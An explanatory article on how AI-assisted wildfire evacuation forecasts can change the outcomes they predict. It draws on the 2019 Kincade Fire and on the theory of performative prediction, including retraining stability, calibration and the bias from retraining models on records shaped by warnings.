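# Forecasts that change their own outcomes in AI-driven emergency warning systems

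## How can a warning change the event it predicts?

Emergency warning systems pair a forecast of a dangerous event with a message telling people what to do. Public agencies run them for wildfires, floods, hurricanes and tornadoes. In wildfire response, artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the detection and, mostly in trials, part of the forecasting. People act on these forecasts, and their actions can change the outcome, which doesn't happen when an astronomer predicts an eclipse. A *performative forecast* is one whose publication or use affects the outcome it predicts.

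*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the formal theory, traces the idea that forecasts can change their own outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that changed the outcome. Morgenstern thought this problem affected forecasts of social events but not natural ones. A wildfire evacuation involves both, because the fire is a natural event that people can partly control and the traffic out of town is caused entirely by people.

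### The Kincade Fire, from ignition to outcome

The Kincade Fire started on the evening of October 23, 2019, outside Geyserville in Sonoma County, California. The power company had cut electricity because of high winds, and the county had opened its emergency operations center that morning to deal with the outage. Because the center was already open, the National Weather Service could tell it about the fire as soon as satellites detected it, before fire dispatchers knew, according to the Sonoma County Department of Emergency Management's *2019 Kincade Fire After Action Report* (2020).

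To decide whom to move, officials needed a forecast of the fire's spread as well as its location. They had fire modeling, field cameras and a Weather Service representative in the room, but people still made the decision. CAL FIRE, the state firefighting agency, chose the areas with input from the county sheriff's office, and staff marked out the zones by hand on a map. Mother Jones' *The Delicate Art and Evolving Science of Wildfire Evacuations* (2019) says the sheriff, Mark Essick, was also thinking of the Tubbs Fire, which had killed 22 people in the county two years earlier, and of the Camp Fire, which had killed 83 the year before.

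*Modeling Evacuation Decisions in the 2019 Kincade fire in California*, by Kuligowski, Zhao and colleagues, describes two levels of message that California officials can send. An *evacuation warning* means there is a potential threat to life or property, and people who need extra time or have pets or livestock should leave immediately. An *evacuation order* means there is an immediate threat to life. It legally closes the area to the public, and anyone who refuses to leave commits a misdemeanor. Outside this legal usage, a warning is any official message that danger is coming.

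The first evacuation order of the Kincade Fire covered Geyserville and went out at 11:34 p.m. on the fire's first night. Sonoma County's *Kincade Fire Evacuation Order Matrix* lists orders covering 44,131 people by 10:00 a.m. on October 26, 83,764 by that evening, and 186,651 by 4:30 the next morning. The emergency department later praised officials for timing evacuations for daylight, which seems inconsistent with the 4:30 a.m. entry. Government Technology's *Early Evacuation Helped Firefighters During the Kincade Fire* lists wireless phone alerts, weather radios, Facebook and sirens on the sheriff's cars among the channels used. The county deliberately repeated its alerts, on the theory that people move only after a second or third message confirms the first.

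About a year after the fire, Kuligowski and colleagues surveyed 270 of the households that had to decide whether to leave. About 80% had left, and 73% recalled an official telling them they had to. Only 13% had seen flames or embers nearby before deciding, so most were reacting more to messages and other people than to the fire. In the researchers' statistical model, households that had received an order from any source had about six times the odds of leaving as otherwise similar households that had not. The respondents were volunteers, mostly women and older than the county average, so the figures are less reliable for Sonoma County as a whole.

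The emergency department put compliance with the Kincade Fire evacuation in Windsor and Healdsburg at almost 100%. It gave the fire modeling some of the credit, since the projections had helped officials explain why people should go. Traffic jams formed on the way out, and one survey respondent needed an hour to drive two blocks, but Mother Jones reported no injuries from the jams. With the streets empty, crews could fight the fire, whereas in 2017 they had spent much of their effort getting people to safety. The Kincade Fire burned 77,758 acres and destroyed 374 structures over 13 days. Four people were injured and nobody died.

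### Where AI enters the chain in 2026

Detection is the most established use of AI in emergency warning systems. Pano AI, a San Francisco company, mounts cameras in pairs, each sweeping 180 degrees every minute with a stated range of ten miles, and an image model checks every frame for smoke. According to IEEE Climate Magazine's *Panoramic AI Cameras Spot Wildfires in Remote Areas* (2026), one of these cameras alerted a utility and the emergency agencies to a 2024 brush fire near Cherry Grove, Oregon, half an hour before the first 911 call. Looking for smoke gives an earlier alert than looking for flames but causes more mistakes. In Aspen, Colorado, the system repeatedly mistook snow blowers preparing the ski slopes for fires. Staff can check an alert by pointing one camera at the spot while the other keeps scanning. WSOC TV's *AI technology helps firefighters detect wildfires before 911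 calls* (2026) describes AI cameras detecting fires across California too.

Satellites that stay over one region are too far away to see a small fire, and those in low orbit pass over only three or four times a day (Callaway, 2026, *Inside the race to spot wildfires before they spiral out of control*). The nonprofit Earth Fire Alliance launched three working satellites in July 2026 and plans more than 50. Google Research is exploring how AI and satellites could scan the world every 20 minutes for fires the size of a car (Lanquist, 2026, *Ask a Scientist*).

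Forecasting where a fire will go is at an earlier stage. Researchers are still testing AI forecasts of fire and smoke behavior (Hossain, *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response*, 2026). In October 2026 the Orange County Fire Authority in California announced a trial of software that lets commanders model how a containment line, a strip that crews clear of anything that could burn, would change a fire's spread (FireRescue1, *Calif. FD to test software simulating wildfire response*, 2026). CAL FIRE uses AI to map buildings, cleared ground around homes, and evacuation routes across 31 million acres (FireRescue1, *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning*, 2026).

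Research groups produce most models of evacuation demand, meaning how many people will leave, when, and by which roads. Slides hosted by NIST, the US standards institute, describe a project to forecast travel demand for emergency managers in real time during a wildfire. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (2025) uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to predict whether a household will evacuate.

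Officials still choose the strategy and give the orders. Jason Fallon, who heads wildfire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, says in *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) that risk decisions need to come from humans. He gives the example of a model with no record that the residents at the end of a road have no cars. But a forecast is still performative if the person giving the orders has read it.

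### Hazard, response and harm

Whether a warning changes the event it predicts depends on the kind of event. *Hazard forecasts* predict the physical event, such as where a fire will be at midnight. *Response forecasts* predict what people will do, and *harm forecasts* predict the resulting deaths or damage.

Tornado sirens don't affect the tornado's path, so a meteorologist can compare the forecast track with the actual one the next morning to see how good the forecast was. But the sirens also send people to their basements, which can change how many people die. A forecast of the death toll is therefore performative, meaning it can influence the outcome it predicts, even if it is based on the same forecast track. This makes it much harder to judge the forecast by comparing it with the actual death toll.

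With wildfire, a forecast of the hazard itself can also change the outcome. If a model predicts that flames will reach a ridge by evening and a commander sends bulldozers there, the fire may never cross it. Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington, whose team accounts for this effect, told Falconer that the team forecasts how several fires will develop under different levels of suppression, then uses the results to recommend where crews should go. A separate forecast for each action the commander might take gives a more accurate description of a fire that people are fighting.

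The effect can start before there is a fire. When forecasts call for dry, windy weather, the power company cuts electricity so that its lines cannot start one. The shutoff doesn't change the wind, so the wind forecast is as easy to check as the tornado track, but a forecast of ignitions that day is harder to check because the shutoff may prevent them. The effect of a forecast also depends on how much crews can do. In the worst of the Kincade Fire, when one weather station recorded gusts of 103 miles per hour, Essick told residents, "You cannot fight this." A forecast of the fire's spread that night probably changed the outcome much less than one for a calm afternoon would have.

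Of the outcomes these systems forecast, warnings most directly affect how people respond. PreventionWeb summarized a survey of 759 people in three US counties in which a mandatory order cut the odds of someone choosing to wait and see by 96%, and a voluntary one by 60%. Evacuation models use these orders as an input. *Predicting and Assessing Wildfire Evacuation Decision-Making Using Machine Learning*, which uses survey data from the Kincade Fire, ranks receiving an order among the most important factors in whether a household leaves. When an official consults such a model before deciding whether to issue an order, its forecast therefore helps determine how many households leave.

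The way researchers measure evacuation delay can also depend on the warning. In *Social Vulnerabilities and Wildfire Evacuations*, Sun, Forrister and colleagues (2024) used phone locations to measure how quickly people left. They took each phone's usual nighttime position as home and counted a departure when the phone first moved more than 400 meters away on the evacuation trip. They defined delay as the time between the official message and that departure, with a delay of zero for anyone who left before the message. This is a sensible measure of how quickly people respond to a warning, but it is undefined where nobody issued one.

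Some people, however, leave without being told to. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating wildfire evacuation decision and departure timing using large-scale GPS data*, found that more than half of the Kincade evacuees were either "self-evacuees," who left before officials told them to, or "shadow evacuees," who lived outside the evacuation zones. A model that attributed every departure to the warning would overstate the warning's effect, although some of these people may well have been reacting to news of warnings elsewhere.

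### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

A *self-defeating forecast* makes the outcome it predicts less likely, as a warning is meant to do. Suppose a model projects that fire will reach a neighborhood overnight and kill people in their homes. Officials warn residents early, everyone leaves, and the fire burns through empty streets. The predicted deaths do not happen, largely because of the forecast.

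A *self-fulfilling forecast* makes the predicted outcome more likely. For example, suppose officials announce that the highway will jam at six o'clock. Every household leaves at five to beat the traffic, and the highway jams. Without the announcement, households might have left at different times throughout the evening.

Neither harm forecasts nor traffic forecasts always change their outcomes in the same direction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use traffic as their example of a prediction that becomes false because people act on it: drivers who hear that a road is clear will switch to it and fill it. Predicting a jam can either ease the jam or move it. Among the Kincade households that left written comments, ten said they had gone early to avoid the evacuation traffic, and five took back roads. If a few people do this, the highway is less crowded, but if everyone does, the jam moves to an earlier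 hour or to the back roads. The direction depends on how many people hear the forecast, how many believe it and what alternatives they have, none of which is a property of the forecast itself.

### Measures of accuracy

Forecasters use standard measures to score warnings. In a hypothetical fire season, a county orders 20 neighborhoods to evacuate, and fire reaches 8 of them, along with 2 neighborhoods that got no order. The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that the event did not follow, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The *probability of detection* is the share of actual events that a warning preceded, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Improving one measure often worsens the other. A county that ordered everyone out on every windy day would detect every fire but have a very high false alarm ratio, and residents might stop listening.

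Many models give probabilities instead of a yes or no, so they need other measures. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, fire reaches about 30 of every 100 neighborhoods to which it gives a 30% chance. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher risk scores to neighborhoods that burn than to those that do not. A model can have one without the other. If 5% of neighborhoods burn in a typical season, a model that gives every neighborhood a 5% chance has excellent calibration but is useless for deciding whom to evacuate.

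All four measures compare a forecast with what happened. In the invented county, the wind may have turned before the fire reached some of the 12 false alarms. In others, crews may have stopped the fire because the forecast sent them to the right street. The false alarm ratio counts both as errors. To distinguish them, we need the *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened under a different action, such as issuing no warning. This can't be observed directly, but the Orange County software attempts to estimate it. Firehouse's *Orange County, CA, Fire Authority to Test Software to Improve Wildfire Response* (2026) describes commanders revisiting historical fires, trying different responses and seeing how the result might have changed. The accuracy of these estimates is limited by the accuracy of the fire simulation.

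### Evaluation and training

Performative forecasts are therefore hard to evaluate. On October 28, 2019, CAL FIRE's *Kincade Fire Incident Update* (2019) listed 90,015 structures under threat, and the final count of destroyed structures was less than half of one percent of that number. This result is consistent with officials having overstated the danger, and some of the surveyed residents did think an evacuation on that scale was unnecessary. It is also consistent with the local fire chief's view that it could have been far worse.

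The other problem is that developers train models on records of emergencies in which people had already received warnings. In the Kincade survey, households that saw flames or embers were, if anything, less likely to evacuate. Kuligowski and colleagues' explanation was that most people left before the fire came close, so those who saw it had mostly already decided to stay. A model fitted to these data without accounting for this could treat visible flames as a reason people stay home. Once officials begin acting on a model's forecasts, those forecasts also affect the records that developers will use to train the next model.

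## What does the theory of performative prediction say?

Morgenstern thought public economic forecasting was hopeless because people react to a forecast and change the outcome. A forecaster can adjust the figure to allow for this, but people then react to the adjusted figure, and it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the first positive answers came in 1954 from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who wrote about prices, and from Herbert Simon, who wrote about elections. A published poll can draw voters toward the leader (the bandwagon effect) or toward the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect).

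Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the forecaster keeps quiet and which don't affect the outcome. They asked when a public prediction can still come true. Like Simon, they found that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

### The fixed-point argument

In a hypothetical example, officials publish a probability f that a household in a fire's path will still be at home when the fire arrives. A higher f frightens more families into leaving, so the forecast is self-defeating. If the true probability after publication is 0.6 − 0.5f, then 60% of such households are still at home when officials publish 0, but only 10% are when they publish 1.

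R(f) is the outcome that a forecast f produces, and both numbers lie between 0 and 1. At f = 0 the outcome can't be below the forecast, and at f = 1 it can't be above it. If R has no jumps, the outcome must therefore equal the forecast for at least one value of f. Here that happens at f = 0.4, where officials publish 40% and 40% of households are at home. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. The proof needs only the intermediate value theorem from basic calculus when the forecast is a single number, but it needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem when the forecast consists of several numbers.

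The argument requires only that the outcome is bounded, that the same forecast always produces the same outcome, and that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. It holds however strongly people react. But it only shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, not how to find one when R is unknown. There may also be several such forecasts when forecasts are self-fulfilling. If families tend to stay when they hear that their neighbors are staying, "10% will stay" and "80% will stay" could both come true, leaving very different numbers of people in the area when the fire arrives.

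### From a single number to a trained model

Machine learning researchers took little notice of this work for decades. Their standard theory assumes that deploying a model doesn't change the process that generates the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption and kept most of the rest of the theory.

In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A record z describes one case. For a household, it holds the features x, such as distance from the fire and number of cars, and the outcome y, which is 1 if the family was still at home and 0 if it had gone. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ did on that record. The new element is the *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of records that results when officials deploy model θ and people respond to it. The *performative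 risk* of a model is its average loss on the records it brings about:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters θ appear twice on the right because changing the model changes both how well it fits a given set of records and the records themselves. In the household example, the model is the single number f, the loss is the squared error (y − f)², and D(f) is a population in which y equals 1 with probability 0.6 − 0.5f.

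A *performatively stable model* is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. To test for stability, a developer collects records while the model is in use and checks whether any other model would have fitted them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts them. A *performatively optimal model* is the one with the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each candidate on the data that candidate would produce. Optimality is much harder to check, since records gathered under one model don't show how people would have responded to another.

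### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. In the idealized version that Perdomo and colleagues studied, developers fit the best model to the data that the last model produced, deploy it, and repeat. If the model is a single number and is scored by squared error, the best fit is the share of households that were still at home. An agency that publishes 0.6 finds that 30% were at home. It retrains and publishes 0.3, which frightens fewer people, and 45% are at home in the next fire. The next forecasts are 0.45, 0.375 and about 0.41, and they settle at the stable forecast, 0.4.

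Whether retraining settles depends on three constants:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models lie a distance d apart, their distributions differ by at most εd. Perdomo and colleagues measure the difference by the earth mover's distance, the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other if probability were a pile of soil. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is just the difference between the two probabilities.
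- The *strong convexity* γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and so how firmly a set of data pins down the best model.
- The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. When the model moves by a distance d, the data shift by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves with a strength of at least γ, the best-fitting model then moves by at most βεd/γ. Each retraining therefore moves the model at most εβ/γ times as far as the one before. This factor is below 1 when ε is less than γ/β, so the steps shrink toward zero. In the household example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so each retraining should at least halve the distance to the stable forecast. The distance halves exactly,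 from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05.

Suppose instead that residents react more strongly to the forecast, so that the true probability is 0.95 − 1.2f, or zero where that would be negative. A self-consistent forecast still exists at about 0.432, but ε is now 1.2, which is over the limit, so retraining moves the forecast away from that value. An agency that starts at 0.4, about three percentage points too low, then publishes 0.47, 0.386, 0.487, 0.366 and 0.511. The forecast reaches zero at the sixteenth retraining and alternates between 0 and 95% from then on. Each model fits the previous fire perfectly but is badly wrong about the next one. Whenever the agency publishes 0, 95% of households are at home when the flames arrive.

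A small ε does not guarantee that retraining will settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line, so γ is zero. The best fit then always lies at one end of the allowed range, and a tiny change in the data can send it to the other end. Retraining jumps between the two ends forever, however weakly people respond.

### Strong responses

When the forecast is a single number, the jumpy town's problem is simple to fix. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyzes retraining in cases like this one, where the outcome is a fixed component plus a multiple of the forecast. The agency can calculate that multiple after two retrainings. The forecast first rose by 0.07, from 0.4 to 0.47, and then fell by 0.084, to 0.386. Dividing the second change by the first gives −1.2, the strength of the feedback. The agency can then work out the fixed component, 0.95,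 and go straight to the stable forecast, 0.432. This assumes exact measurements. If each fire reached only 100 households, the sampling error would be about five percentage points, nearly as large as the changes themselves.

Hardt's other remedy is regularization, which here means penalizing large forecasts. Developers normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but it also damps the feedback. A penalty of 0.5 divides every update by 1.5, and the jumpy town's forecasts settle at about 0.35. At that forecast, 53% of households are still at home, so the published figure is far too low unless someone corrects it afterward using the feedback strength. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that adding enough regularization to force convergence can also eliminate the stable models worth finding.

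The main result of Anagnostides and colleagues is that, for models with many parameters, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by even a small margin. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Computer scientists know of no efficient algorithm for finding one and don't expect one to exist. The result holds even for squared error and a linear response, as in the household example. A stable forecast for the town is easy to find only because the town has a single number to forecast.

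### Three targets for one forecast

The stable forecast of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but a forecast of 0.425 has a lower expected squared error. For a forecast f, the family is at home with probability 0.6 − 0.5f, and the squared error is then (1 − f)². Otherwise it is f². The expected squared error is therefore 0.6 − 1.7f + 2f², which is lowest at f = 0.425.

| Forecast f | What it achieves | Households still at home | Expected squared error |
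|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Stable and calibrated | 40% | 0.240 |
| 0.425 | Lowest error (performatively optimal) | 38.75% | 0.23875 |
| 1 | Fewest people left behind | 10% | 0.900 |

The optimal forecast overstates the true probability by almost four points. It still has the lowest error because the higher forecast pushes the probability down from 40%, and a yes-or-no outcome is easier to predict the further its probability is from 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error: *learning*, which means fitting current conditions, and *steering*, which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. Raising the forecast from 0.4 to 0.425 adds 0.000625 to the error on the existing data and subtracts 0.001875 by changing what people do. In this case steering happens to get a few more people to leave, but if people responded differently to the forecast, it could just as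 easily get them to stay.

An emergency manager wants neither number, because the fewest people are at home when officials publish 100%. But that forecast is very inaccurate, since nine families in ten have left. Publishing it also works only if residents believe a figure that they would soon learn to distrust.

The framework can represent the manager's aim with a different loss. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that a loss can favor a particular outcome instead of accuracy. If the loss is y, which is 1 for every household left behind, the performatively optimal forecast is 1. But every model is stable with this loss, because in any fixed set of records the number of households left behind is the same whatever a new model would have predicted. Stability therefore can't help an agency choose a model, and retraining on past fires can't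 lead it toward the optimal forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly. The gap is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can vary with the data. For the household, this bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.025. However, the theorem compares two models under the same loss, so it doesn't limit the distance between an accurate forecast and a useful one.

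### Abrupt responses

So far a small change in the forecast has had a small effect. But an official either issues an evacuation order or doesn't, so a small change can also have a large effect. Suppose a county orders people out whenever the forecast is 0.5 or higher, and that 10% of households are still at home after an order and 70% without one. No forecast can be right, because any forecast below 0.5 leads to an outcome of 0.7 and any other forecast leads to 0.1. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0.7 and 0.1, so the county evacuates in every second fire. The 1954 argument also fails here, because the outcome drops from 0.7 to 0.1 at the threshold without ever equaling the forecast.

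Thresholds are common wherever predictions guide action. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites the example of Wisconsin public schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

Farina and Perdomo let the forecaster randomize. An online algorithm updates its model after each round of data, and it has *no regret* if its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. They proved that picking at random among the models such an algorithm has produced is stable however people respond, even if their response is discontinuous. In the county with the threshold, a stable mixture publishes 0.5 in a third of fires and slightly under 0.5 in the rest. On average half the households are at home, which matches the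 forecast, and no single model would have fitted the combined records noticeably better.

This would be a poor way to handle an emergency, because the county would issue orders at random and half of its households would be at home when the fire came, compared with 10% if it always gave the order. The mathematics is correct, but stability only means that the agency has no reason to retrain its model.

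### Calibrated forecasts that are no use

In a 2025 paper, Perdomo answers Morgenstern's question by showing that forecasters can always find accurate, calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the forecasts affect outcomes. He assumes that a forecast can change the outcome but not the features, so a prediction may persuade a family to leave but doesn't change how far their home is from the fire. The forecasts are also *multicalibrated*, meaning that they are calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. For example, they could match the observed rate among households without cars.

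One algorithm he uses, from 2005, starts by adding up its past errors (outcome minus forecast) for each possible forecast p between 0 and 1, giving more weight to errors from cases like the present one and forecasts close to p. If the total is still positive at p = 1, its comparable forecasts have been too low, and it forecasts 1. Otherwise, if the total is zero or negative at p = 0, it forecasts 0. In all other cases it picks a p at which the weighted errors cancel. With forecasts chosen this way, errors can't accumulate in one direction, however people respond. The finished forecaster then draws at random from the rules the algorithm used as it ran. Simon had to assume that the public's response was continuous, but this method only needs the algorithm's measure of similarity to be continuous, which its designer controls.

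The calibration has a limit. In the lottery county, anyone who sorted the fires by the exact published figure would find 10% of households at home after one figure and 70% after the other. Perdomo's guarantee for abrupt responses does not rule this out, because it covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and such tests barely distinguish two almost identical figures.

He also shows that a forecaster can pass all of these tests and be as inaccurate as possible. In his example, the true probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly more is calibrated. Yet the expected squared error is 0.25, the worst that any forecast could produce in this setting, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes.

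An evacuation example of this would be a town where families do whatever they hear that other families will do. Publishing a forecast that 0% of families will stay home would leave 1% at home, while publishing 100% would keep 99% at home. The squared error would be 0.01 in both cases, so a system rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the forecast that empties the town.

So Morgenstern was wrong that public forecasts of social events can't be right. But calibration is weaker evidence of a good forecast when the forecast affects its outcome, because a forecaster can be calibrated by settling on a bad outcome that the forecasts help cause.

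### Slow responses and long memories

The original distribution map depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data both times. It also leaves out how long people take to respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), contrasts drivers, who adjust to new route recommendations within hours, with loan applicants, who may need years to learn how a bank's model treats them. Researchers represent such delays with a *transition map*, in which the new data depend on both the previous data and the deployed model.

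In one simple version, part of the population responds to each new forecast and the rest behave as they did before. Suppose that half of the jumpy town responds in each fire. If 40% of households stayed last time and the agency publishes 0.4, the share that stays is 43.5% in the next fire and 43.15% in the one after. With retraining, the share quickly settles at about 43.2%. Residents who respond slowly reduce the swings that made the earlier forecasts inaccurate.

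On the other hand, early results are misleading when families respond slowly. In the example of the calmer household, the stable forecast is 0.4. If 60% of families stayed home in the last fire, the agency might publish 0.4 and see only half of them respond. The other half would behave as before, so 50% would stay home. An agency that judged its model on this one fire would discard the forecast, even though it would become accurate if the agency kept publishing it.

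People may also respond to a forecaster's record. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a 2024 model by Góis and others in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust in the forecaster, which changes how people react to later predictions. Farina and Perdomo extended their guarantee to responses that depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. The guarantee is limited because it compares the forecaster's average loss with that of a fixed model on the data that actually occurred. If false alarms in the first year had led residents to ignore warnings, the fixed model would also be scored on data shaped by their indifference. A different model might have kept their trust, but the comparison would not account for that.

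Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish shifts with outside causes, such as an aging patient population, from shifts that a model causes. For example, a hospital model flags a patient as likely to return, staff follow up, and the patient stays well. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, account for both kinds of shift by letting the distribution map vary over time. For wildfire warnings, drought and new housing would be outside changes, while the forecasts would cause the public's response to warnings. Both kinds of change appear in the records as differences between one fire and the next.

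### Assumptions that rare disasters violate

Retraining has to be repeated, and large fires are rare in any one place. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), a second paper by the same pair, analyzes how many times a developer must deploy a new model to reach stability. For a model with d parameters and a tolerated error e, its method needs roughly d × log(1/e) deployments, far fewer than earlier methods need. When the tolerated error is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. With ten parameters and an error of 0.01, the formula still gives about 46 deployments, and it leaves out constant factors. Farina and Perdomo have in mind a social media platform that might deploy a few dozen models a year. Sonoma County's Tubbs and Kincade fires were two years apart. With one deployment per fire at that rate, 46 deployments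 would take about 90 years.

The convergence proofs are based on the assumption that records are independent draws, but a single fire can involve thousands of households that share the same wind, roads and evacuation orders. Records from a thousand families who left by one highway on one night are therefore closer to one observation of how a town responds than to a thousand. Agencies could pool data on fires from many counties, but they would then have to assume that people in those counties respond alike.

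People's response to a forecast also changes between fires. The sheriff had the Tubbs Fire in mind during the Kincade Fire, and many residents must have too. A forecast published in 2019 probably had a different effect from the same forecast in 2016, but a map without memory assigns both the same effect. Families also move away in the years between fires, and the newcomers may never have heard a siren.

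In its simplest reading, Perdomo's result on calibration treats each household separately. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this kind of theory assumes the outcome in each case depends only on the forecast for that case. In an evacuation, a family that leaves adds a car to the road its neighbors need, and the sight of its empty driveway may persuade them to prepare to leave too. A forecast for one street can therefore change the outcome on another.

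The assumption that people respond smoothly is also doubtful. Farina and Perdomo call the standard restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice" because decisions often depend on a threshold, as evacuation orders do.

The lack of measurements is a more basic problem than any of these. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying different models in the real world and observing the response. Such a study would be expensive, and with some kinds of data it could be unethical, as it plainly would be with evacuation forecasts. Researchers instead test their methods on simulated responses, or on real data with an invented response added. No emergency agency can therefore currently check whether ε < γ/β. A developer can calculate γ and β from the loss function, but ε measures how strongly residents respond to the forecast. Without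 an estimate of ε, an agency can't tell whether its town responds like the one with a slope of 0.5, where retraining would settle within a few fires, or like the one with a slope of 1.2, where every retraining makes the next forecast worse.

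## Why can an effective warning system look inaccurate?

An agency that can't measure how people respond to its forecasts usually judges the forecasts by comparing them with what happened. If the warnings prevented some of the predicted harm, this comparison can make a good model look inaccurate.

Suppose a county has 1,000 zones, and 100 of them would suffer casualties in a bad fire season if nobody issued warnings. A model flags 100 zones as dangerous. It is right about 80 of them and misses the other 20 dangerous zones. With no warnings, its false alarm ratio would be 20%, and its *sensitivity*, the medical term for the probability of detection, would be 80%.

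Now the county warns every flagged zone, and the warnings reduce the number of flagged zones with casualties from 80 to 20. The 20 dangerous zones that the model missed get no warning and still have casualties. The model's forecasts haven't changed, but 80 of its 100 warnings now look like false alarms, and it seems to have caught only 20 of the 40 zones with casualties.

| | No warnings | Warnings prevent 75% of harm | Warnings prevent 97.5% of harm |
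|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged zones with casualties (of 100) | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| Unflagged zones with casualties (of 900) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent false alarm ratio | 20% | 80% | 98% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 9% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the usual measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen zone with casualties has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen zone without them, counting a tie as half. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. For a model that only flags or doesn't flag each zone, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and *specificity*, the share of zones without casualties that the model left unflagged.

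In the last column, 2% of flagged zones have casualties, compared with 2.2% of the others. A model retrained on these records would therefore rank the flagged zones as slightly safer than the rest. If the county followed this ranking and stopped warning the flagged zones, 80 of them would have casualties in the next such season. The ranking reverses only when warnings prevent more than about 97% of the harm, which would be hard for any warning to achieve. But even if warnings prevented only 75% of the harm, the retrained model would underestimate the danger, putting the risk in a flagged zone at 20% when the risk without a warning is 80%.

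*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares this kind of retraining to a health service that vaccinates widely against flu, sees little flu the next year and decides it no longer needs the vaccine. The paper also proves that a more accurate fitting method can produce a model that performs worse than its predecessor once people act on the scores. An agency that looked only at performance might then keep the older model.

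A bad model could also produce the results in the middle column of the table. Suppose only 20 of the 100 flagged zones had ever been in danger and the residents ignored the warnings. The county would record the same casualties in the same numbers of flagged and unflagged zones, so every accuracy measure would be identical, even though the warnings would have spared no zones instead of 60.

An evacuation can make a forecast of harm look wrong without changing whether the fire arrives. If a system flags 100 zones and fire burns through 80 of them after most people have left, its forecast of the fire's arrival was right for 80 zones, whatever the casualty count. An agency that records arrivals separately from casualties can still check the hazard forecast, unless fire crews changed how the fire spread.

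### The evidence from hospitals

Researchers have documented this problem best in hospitals. Many hospitals use an early warning score, which combines measurements such as pulse and blood pressure and prompts staff to check on a patient when the total is high. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with training a new model on these hospitals' records. If the old score prompts staff to help in time and the patient recovers, the training data labels that patient a "control," someone to whom nothing bad happened. The new model may then learn to find patients who will deteriorate even with treatment, and overlook those whom treatment could save.

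Logan Ellis and colleagues used data from King's College Hospital in London to test how well hemoglobin and age each predicted death within 24 hours. Hemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A low level can be a sign of bleeding, which doctors can treat, but they can't change a patient's age. Hemoglobin did no better than chance, while age was a far stronger predictor. The researchers ask whether a doctor called to see an anemic patient should check on the oldest person on the ward instead.

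This is the pattern we would expect if doctors were good at treating bleeding. But hemoglobin could also be a weak predictor for other reasons. Many people live with anemia for years, for instance. The experiment has no untreated patients to compare with, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to treatment. Adding blood transfusions to the model wouldn't tell us, because doctors give transfusions to patients who are already in danger. This is *confounding*, a distortion that arises when whatever prompted an action also affects the outcome.

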